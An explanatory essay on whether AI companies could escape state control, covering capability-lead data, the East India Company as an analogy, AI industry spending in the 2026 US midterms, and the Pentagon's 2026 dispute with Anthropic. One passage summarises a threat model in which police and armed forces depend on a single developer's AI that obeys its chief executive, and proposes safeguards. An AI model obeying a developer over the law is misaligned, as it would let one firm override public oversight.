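The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. After another model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The figures date from July 2026.

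These figures count each new leading model as a change of lead, even when it comes from the company that was already ahead. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, each scoring higher than the last. So a company can stay ahead for longer than seven weeks, though its margin may be tiny. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, at 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

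Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit what a leading AI company can charge. A customer who can run a slightly older system without paying its maker will pay extra only for a newer model's improvements over it. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at about three months. The gap is larger for some skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the leading open-weight model in October 2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier.

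The true gap may be wider because developers can tune models to particular tests, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Developers also use some models internally that outsiders can't test. Even so, the evidence shows leads of months, while a company would need a monopoly of 3 to 31 years in the table above.

A short lead could matter far more if AI began to improve itself quickly. If progress became ten times faster, a rival four months behind would trail by the equivalent of 40 months of progress at today's pace. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, which makes this argument, there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have vastly more powerful systems than anyone else. The record since 2024 is therefore strong evidence against a lasting monopoly under present conditions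 but weaker evidence about a period of much faster progress.

Even a company with such a lead would operate inside a state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) compares a private company, a government project and an international consortium, and considers the company the least likely to rule the world, because the company's government starts with far more military and police power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force or threaten to. Britain's relations with the East India Company, which governed a large part of India, are a long historical test of that reasoning.

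### A trading company with an army

Elizabeth I chartered the Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Its shareholders elected directors, who ran it from London. A charter of 1661 let it send warships and soldiers to its settlements and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. The Company depended on the state for its monopoly and paid for extensions partly by lending the government money. By 1744 these loans, including those made by a rival it had merged with, came to £4.2 million.

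For most of its first 150 years in India, the Company traded from a few fortified ports. In the 1740s and 1750s, wars with its French rival led it to recruit and train large numbers of Indian infantry, known as sepoys. Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in June 1757 with about 3,000 soldiers, most of them sepoys. He had conspired with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept much of the opposing army out of the fight. The Company then put Mir Jafar on the throne.

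Mir Jafar and his successor handed the Company the taxes of several districts, which helped it pay for more soldiers. In October 1764 the Company defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, at Buxar. The following August the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes and run civil justice in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, home to some 20 million people or more. In return he was to receive 2.6 million rupees a year.

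Clive told the directors in September 1765 to expect about 25 million rupees a year in revenue. He subtracted 6 million for civil and military costs, 4.2 million for Bengal's nominal ruler and 2.6 million for the emperor. That left 12.2 million rupees, which he converted to £1,650,900. At the same exchange rate, the total expected revenue was about £3.4 million, nearly a third of the roughly £11 million that the British government raised at home. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue is equal to a far smaller fraction of the US government's revenue.

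The Company reached this position by using soldiers to win the right to tax and spending the revenue on more soldiers, not through the compound growth of its sales. By 1805 its armies numbered more than 150,000.

### Friends in Parliament and the rescue of 1773

Long before it governed Bengal, the Company spent money to protect its monopoly. James Mill's *The History of British India* (1817) describes a parliamentary inquiry in 1695 into the Company's payments to "great men". The payments had seldom exceeded £1,200 a year before the revolution of 1688 but reached nearly £90,000 in 1693.

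Later the Company's leaders sat in Parliament. Laurence Sulivan, the most powerful director of the period, sat in the House of Commons from 1762 to 1774. Clive sat there from 1761 until his death in 1774, with a small group of followers. He had taken £234,000 for himself after Plassey, and other men who came home rich from India also bought seats. They did not form a single party, though. Clive and Sulivan were bitter rivals who fought for control of the Company by creating extra shareholder votes.

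Despite the Company's influence, Parliament claimed part of its new revenue in 1767, requiring it to pay the state £400,000 a year. Parliament also limited dividends, but the shareholders still wanted more, and the dividend rose to 12.5% in 1771.

Clive's surplus never reached the size he had promised, because military costs rose and officials enriched themselves. Famine struck Bengal in 1769–70. Warren Hastings, who became the Company's governor there in 1772, estimated that the famine had killed a third of the inhabitants, although later estimates vary widely. He also reported that tax collections in 1771 had exceeded those of 1768, and that officials had kept them up by force.

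A banking crisis in June 1772 then made it hard to borrow in London. The Company had large unsold stocks of tea, bills from Bengal to pay and debts to the Bank of England. That summer it asked the government for help. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and suspended its annual payment of £400,000 to the government. In return, Parliament limited the Company's dividends to 6% until it had repaid the loan.

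Parliament intervened in the Company's management with the Regulating Act of the same year. The act created a governor-general of Bengal, with authority over the other British settlements on war and treaties, and named Hastings and a council of four to govern for the first five years. It set up a royal court in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India about government, war and revenue. It also doubled the shareholding needed for a vote, from £500 to £1,000, to make it harder to pack shareholder meetings. The Company and the City of London protested that the act violated chartered rights but could not stop it.

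The new arrangement worked badly. The governor-general had one vote in the council and a second to break ties, and three of the other four members outvoted Hastings for most of his first two years under the act.

### Fox's bill and Pitt's compromise

In November 1783 Charles James Fox, who led the government with Lord North, tried to take all political control away from the directors. His bill would have named seven commissioners to govern British India for four years. They would also have controlled appointments, which were valuable because a post in India could make a man rich. All seven were allies of Fox and North, so opponents accused the ministers of seizing the Company's patronage for their own party.

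The Commons passed the bill by 208 votes to 102. The Company campaigned hard against it. George III, who detested Fox, let it be known that he would consider anyone who voted for it his enemy. The House of Lords rejected it by 95 votes to 76 on 17 December. The king dismissed the ministry and made William Pitt prime minister, and Pitt won a general election the following spring.

The defeat of Fox's India Bill in December 1783 was the Company's greatest political success, but the Company owed much of it to the king and did not recover its independence. Its influence did help it get a form of state control that it could tolerate. Pitt consulted the directors and offered them milder terms than Fox had. His India Act of August 1784 left them in office and in charge of trade and appointments, but put their political decisions under ministers.

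### Who decided under joint rule

The 1784 act created a Board of Control of up to six royal advisers, including a secretary of state and the chancellor of the exchequer. The Board could read all the Company's papers. Before the directors sent instructions to India on government, war or revenue, they had to submit a draft to the Board, which could rewrite it. The directors could object, but then had to send the Board's version. If the directors failed to produce a draft the Board had asked for, the Board could write the instructions itself.

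| Decision | Directors | Ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Decided | Had no general power over it |
| Taxes and civil government in India | Drafted instructions | Could change them and insist |
| War and treaties | A secret committee of at most three passed on orders | Could give orders that the other directors did not see |
| Appointments | Chose most officials | Could have the Crown remove them |
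| Removing a governor-general | Could do it alone | Could do it through the Crown |

Ministers usually got their way on policy. In 1787 they decided to send four more army regiments to India at the Company's expense, and the directors refused to pay. Pitt took the dispute to Parliament, which in 1788 passed an act confirming that the Board could spend Indian revenue in this way. The directors had nobody to appeal to, because the ministers they were arguing with led the majority in Parliament. Indian taxpayers bore most of the cost of invading Afghanistan in the late 1830s, but Sir John Hobhouse, a later president of the Board, told a parliamentary committee that the invasion was his doing and that the directors had no part in it.

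The directors had more power over appointments and dismissals. In 1806 they refused to make Lord Lauderdale, the ministers' candidate, governor-general. The ministers then had the Crown remove Sir George Barlow, whom the directors preferred, and both sides settled on Lord Minto. In 1844 the directors dismissed Lord Ellenborough as governor-general against the government's wishes.

The Company's directors also knew more about India than the Board did. The Board had a small staff, while experts in the Company's London office, including James Mill and his son, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, drafted most of the instructions. The two sides usually exchanged informal drafts before the official one, so many disagreements never became open disputes. Ministers could overrule the Company on anything they cared about, but left much of the routine work to people the directors had hired.

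### The Crown takes over

Parliament continued to remove the Company's privileges each time it renewed the charter. In 1813 it ended the monopoly on trade with India, except for tea. In 1833 it ended the monopoly on trade with China and closed the Company's commercial business, leaving the Company to govern India on behalf of the Crown. Shareholders still received £630,000 a year from Indian taxes, a return of 10.5% on £6 million of stock. In 1853 Parliament cut the number of directors from 24 to 18 and let the Crown choose six of them. It also opened civil service posts in India to competitive examination, which took away most of the directors' remaining patronage.

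In May 1857 sepoys at Meerut rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. Britain sent large reinforcements to suppress it, and ministers blamed the system of double government. John Stuart Mill wrote the Company's petition against abolition, but it failed. The Government of India Act received royal assent on 2 August 1858, and the Crown took over on 1 November. A secretary of state replaced both the Board of Control and the directors, and the Company's armies passed to the Crown. The shareholders kept receiving dividends for 16 years after the Company lost its remaining power to govern, until the government bought them out in 1874 at £200 for each £100 of stock.

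The Company could not use its large army to resist Britain, because its soldiers were in India, months away by sea. Its directors, head office and most of its shareholders were in England, under English courts, and the Royal Navy controlled the route between the two countries. Its right to trade and govern expired unless Parliament renewed it. Although the Company could overthrow a government in Bengal, it could influence the British government only by lobbying. Its history therefore supports Forethought's view that a company's home government is well placed to take it over, even when the company has its own soldiers and tax base, and does not support the idea that a company can outgrow the state that charters it.

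The Company's history is less reassuring about how long a government takes to gain control. Britain took 85 years to move from the Regulating Act to full control, and it acted most decisively after a financial collapse and a rebellion. Meanwhile, the people of Bengal lived through famine and war, and the transfer to the Crown gave them no vote. A government facing the growth rates described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* might have only months to establish control.

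An AI developer could also become powerful at home in a way the Company never did. British ministers did not rely on the Company to police London or defend the English coast. Planned Obsolescence describes a future where the police and armed forces depend on a single developer's AI because no other system is good enough to protect them from it. If that AI obeyed the developer's chief executive, the government's greater force would be of little use. Planned Obsolescence suggests requiring developers to sell outsiders any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the developer, and having a third party check that they do both.

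When the Crown took over the Company's rule of India in 1858, it kept most of the Company's civil officials in their posts, and tax collection continued much as before. A government that seized an AI developer could take its weights and data centres, but it would need the researchers to stay to build the next model.

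## AI companies' money in the 2026 US elections

A company can influence its government without outgrowing it. The East India Company influenced British ministers through loans, gifts and allies in Parliament. AI companies and their investors tried something similar in the US midterm elections of November 2026, when voters chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Two rival networks of political committees spent a total of about $117 million, by the larger of the available counts.

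### Who paid

Each AI network combined super PACs with 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Most of the money for candidates passed through the super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The nonprofits can keep their donors secret, but electing candidates cannot be their main activity.

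The political group Leading the Future began in August 2025. It supports a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws, and it copied the structure of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The main committee collects the money. Think Big spends it on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones, while a nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns on issues without naming its donors. By the end of March 2026, the main committee had raised $75.5 million, $75 million of it from four people, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

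The network publicly claimed to have raised much more than its filings show. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that the network raised more than $125 million in 2025, while Leading the Future reported receipts of $50.3 million to the FEC for that year. Some of the difference may be pledges, which donors can withdraw, and some may have gone to the nonprofit.

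Public First, the rival network, wants stricter rules. Its leaders are former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and a bipartisan one also called Public First. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and $20 million more in July. Many news reports treated the first gift as election money, but Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence any candidate's election. The company disclosed this condition only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*.

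Money given on such a condition can still help candidates indirectly. A 501(c)(4) group can usually spend a little under half of its budget on elections. If other donors gave it $40 million, it could spend almost $20 million on elections. With Anthropic's $40 million for public education added to its budget, it could spend nearly all of the other donors' money on elections.

The public does not know who most of those other donors are. Of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy had raised by the end of September, $15.4 million came from Public First Action, according to Transformer. Some employees of AI companies gave openly. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the bipartisan super PAC more than $2 million in the second quarter, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. The OpenAI staff were funding opponents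 of a network that OpenAI's president had helped fund.

Meta concentrated on state politics. It set up a super PAC partly to counter state efforts to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Other Meta committees worked on races in Texas and Illinois. Two funds, of $45 million and $20 million, were still inactive in June, when *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) put the company's spending on candidates at $1.9 million.

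### A primary in Manhattan

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most capable AI models. In 2026 he sought the Democratic nomination for an open House seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary effectively decides who wins. Leading the Future began advertising against him in December 2025. In its first advertisement, the group accused him of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" and claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, were backing him. The claim about Bankman-Fried was inaccurate, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

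Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million to support him, and a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen brought the total on his side to around $18 million. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, as City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reported.

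AI money for Bores ($18 million) was more than twice the AI money against him ($8 million), and he lost. Lasher was the favourite. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the governor, Kathy Hochul, had both endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Nobody knows how Bores would have done if both networks had spent nothing, so his loss doesn't show that the money against him beat him or that the money for him was useless. The attacks may have helped him by making him better known and bringing in money from people who wanted AI regulation.

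Leading the Future stopped a candidate, but Lasher pledged to pursue that candidate's agenda on AI regulation and told his supporters that he would not take his cues from either company. The network also lost donors because of the victory. Brockman cancelled a planned gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

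Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that committees spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. On this view, Leading the Future was warning them that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input would become a target. It is hard to tell whether such a warning worked, because success would mean that some bills were never introduced.

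### What a win rate measures

Both networks could point to winners in November. The table gives their records, with direct spending on candidates as the FEC data showed it.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending on candidates | $37.3m in 50 races (22 November) | $23.3m in 14 races (22 October) |
| Total spending | At least $54m | Over $63m, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
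| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

The totals in the second row probably include money that does not count as direct spending on a candidate, such as issue advertising and gifts to other committees. The FEC-based figure for Public First comes from Citation Needed's *Public First* and predates election day.

A committee can win 85% of its races, as Leading the Future did, without changing any result. For example, a committee that backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and 8 in even contests should expect 38 wins from the safe seats and 4 from the others. That is 42 out of 48, even if its money has no effect. If its money raises the chances of those 8 from 50% to 60%, the expected total rises by only 0.8 of a seat, which nobody could tell apart from luck.

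These probabilities are invented, but the network's choices did resemble the example. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that in the general election the network supported candidates in seats that observers largely saw as safe. A few days before the vote, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarised The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

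Leading the Future mostly lost when it took risks. It spent $5.2 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The whole country swung towards the Democrats, so these defeats do not prove that the money had no effect. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as both AI networks combined, and lost his most expensive race, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

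Spending has a better chance of changing the result in a primary, where candidates share a party label and voters often know little about them. According to CNBC, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries by July, one had lost and two had not yet had theirs. But many of them were already front-runners. Both networks spent money on Kevin Hern, the favourite for the Republican Senate nomination in Oklahoma, even though they cannot both have expected him to carry out their policies.

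### From a winner to a vote

A candidate who wins with a committee's help may still not support the policies its donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main Democratic beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails for AI.

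Donors can more reliably expect a hearing. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested this with a randomised experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. All the prospective attendees had given money to political campaigns, but the requests were randomly assigned to describe them as either donors or constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff took part in 12.5% of cases when the request described them as donors, compared with 2.4% when it described them as constituents.

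The experiment measured meetings, not votes, and covered only one party's offices and one bill. It also didn't involve anyone who could spend $8 million to end a politician's career. But it gives a reason for an interest group to fund candidates who were going to win anyway. Access is most valuable to a group that wants to block legislation. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so an opponent needs only a few allies in key positions.

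### State laws and the attempt to override them

The industry's main goal, a federal law cancelling state AI laws, would normally need 60 Senate votes too. In 2025 supporters of such a law put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. The House passed the bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. An attempt to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill also failed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. After the midterms the committees were still fighting over whether Congress should override the states.

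The companies had more success in softening individual state laws.

| Measure | What companies wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic tentatively backed an amended version | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it; several others preferred federal rules | Newsom signed a narrower law, mainly about transparency |
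| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Leading the Future's donors opposed strict state rules | Hochul signed a weaker version |
| Federal override of state laws (2025–26) | Leading the Future wanted it | Congress did not pass it |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed required large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. It also banned them from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. Before signing the bill in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The duties to publish protocols and report incidents remained, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

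Election spending probably did little to cause these changes. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before Leading the Future existed, and the advertisements against Bores started in the same month that Hochul signed his bill. Lobbying and the governors' own worries about driving an industry away are likelier causes. All of these states still regulated the companies to some extent. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, have since won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

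### Lobbyists and former officials

Companies can lobby at any time, including about legal details that voters never hear about. OpenAI increased its federal lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but that covered all of its interests, not only AI. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic predate most of their revenue growth and exclude lobbying in the states, where AI laws were passing.

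AI companies have also recruited former government officials. In 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board. Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. Former officials bring expertise, so hiring them is not in itself evidence that a company is buying influence. But lobbyists' clients pay for contacts as well as knowledge. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by an average of 24%, even though their expertise had not changed.

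### Why there is so little money in politics

The two networks' $117 million equals less than eight hours of revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate. If money could buy policy at that price, it is odd that companies do not spend far more. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) examine this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Defence firms, for example, gave about $10.6 million in the 2000 election cycle, while the government was spending some $134 billion on defence procurement. They argue that contributions buy little. Most of the money came from individuals, who seemed to give because they enjoyed taking part. The paper also reviews about 40 studies of whether contributions affect legislators' votes. In roughly three out of four cases, the effect was statistically insignificant or in the wrong direction.

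Their paper predates the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United, which let corporations spend unlimited amounts on federal elections if they did not coordinate with candidates. Corporations reported spending a record $517 million on the 2026 midterms, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*. That is still tiny compared with the value of federal policy. Donors could also have strong influence while spending little if threats worked, because a donor whom politicians feared would seldom have to spend the money.

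In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined whose wishes became law. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. In a statistical model that included the opinions of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups, the middle group's opinions had almost no effect. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported.

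Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class mostly want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals in the same data. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. The affluent people in the study had household incomes of around $146,000 in 2012, so the data are weak evidence of what a billionaire founder could obtain. The finding that interest groups had a substantial effect of their own is more relevant to AI companies.

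Great wealth might damage a democracy even if its owners never made a political donation. *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rau and Stokes, 2025) compared democracies across the world and found that income inequality was one of the strongest predictors of which ones would elect leaders who later weakened courts, the press or elections. Very unequal democracies were at risk even if they were rich and long-established. A comparison of countries cannot prove that inequality was the cause, but if it was, AI could raise the risk by widening the gap between owners and workers.

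### If the companies agreed

Money from the AI industry has so far gone to both sides of the debate over regulation. If all of it had been spent against Bores in Manhattan, he would have faced about $26 million of hostile spending with no comparable support. Legislators would also lose allies inside the industry if it were united against regulation. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, for example, made it harder to argue that no leading developer could accept the law.

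The cryptocurrency industry is more united than the AI industry, and its record shows what AI companies might achieve if they agreed. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and he lost. The next year Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. But Brown won in 2026, even though the industry spent another $64 million to keep him out of the Senate.

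Agreement among AI developers would probably help them most on questions that voters ignore. In research that Rogelberg cited in June, voters ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues by importance. By November, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to an exit poll in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Politicians have less reason to follow donors on a subject that angry voters are watching. The details of a tax on AI profits or a government contract attract less attention, and developers' interests could be more closely aligned on those than on safety rules.

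Donors also have to worry about what the government might do to them. After Leading the Future hired a former aide to the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, a person close to Trump's thinking called the hire "a slap in the face". The network's first advertisement for a candidate then praised a "Trump conservative", and it later backed several Senate candidates whom Trump had endorsed. Anthropic's $20 million donation did not protect it from the Pentagon, which moved against the company within weeks.

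## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the US government gave Anthropic three days to change its terms. Although the government owned no part of the company, within a week it had used its leverage as a large customer and its power to tell its own suppliers whom to avoid. It had also threatened to use a Korean War law that lets a president direct private production.

### The contract and its two limits

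US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's summary of the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI also won Pentagon contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

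Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed officials to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic could enforce these bans only through the contract. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The Pentagon raised no security concern about the limits at the time, and gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

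In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans, and Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Only a change in the law could answer that objection. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause, though better models might be.

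On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have breached a general policy.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

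Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other. A supply-chain risk is a danger to national security, while invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Donald Trump responded on social media the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period.

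Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Google, for example, rented computing power to Anthropic and had a Pentagon contract. Read literally, the order would have made it give up one or the other. A developer that depends on a few very large suppliers is vulnerable to this kind of boycott, whoever owns its shares.

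Hours after the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. The deal gave the Pentagon another source of advanced AI almost at once, which greatly weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just gained from Anthropic's loss.

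Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The government's written justification in the California case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael was the under secretary for research, but Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

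### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
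| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Does the company need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |

In California, the government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to models it had delivered, and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence that it would. Michael wrote in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government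 wanted to make an example of a critic, and permanently barred it from enforcing the measures. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* noted that her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached a different conclusion about the same dispute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear more of them. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found no retaliation. It blamed the break on the contract terms, because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and had kept seeking a deal.

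Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), she read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" and thought it covered only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. The article added that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could also count as a risk. The same presumably applies to any AI developer that trains its model to refuse some requests, including OpenAI.

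The two rulings are compatible on what the government may do. It may stop buying from Anthropic and keep Claude out of defence work, but it may not order every defence contractor to shun the company. The rulings conflict on the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit explains the decision to change supplier well, since Anthropic had refused a term that Hegseth wanted in every contract. Lin's finding of retaliation is more persuasive on why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which the D.C. Circuit's account does not explain.

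After the D.C. ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The ruling did not bar the rest of the government from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

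### What the Defense Production Act lets a president order

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so no court decided whether the act could have forced Anthropic to give way. Congress passed it in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). The act lets a president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and offer loans or guaranteed purchases to expand production. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a priority order risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

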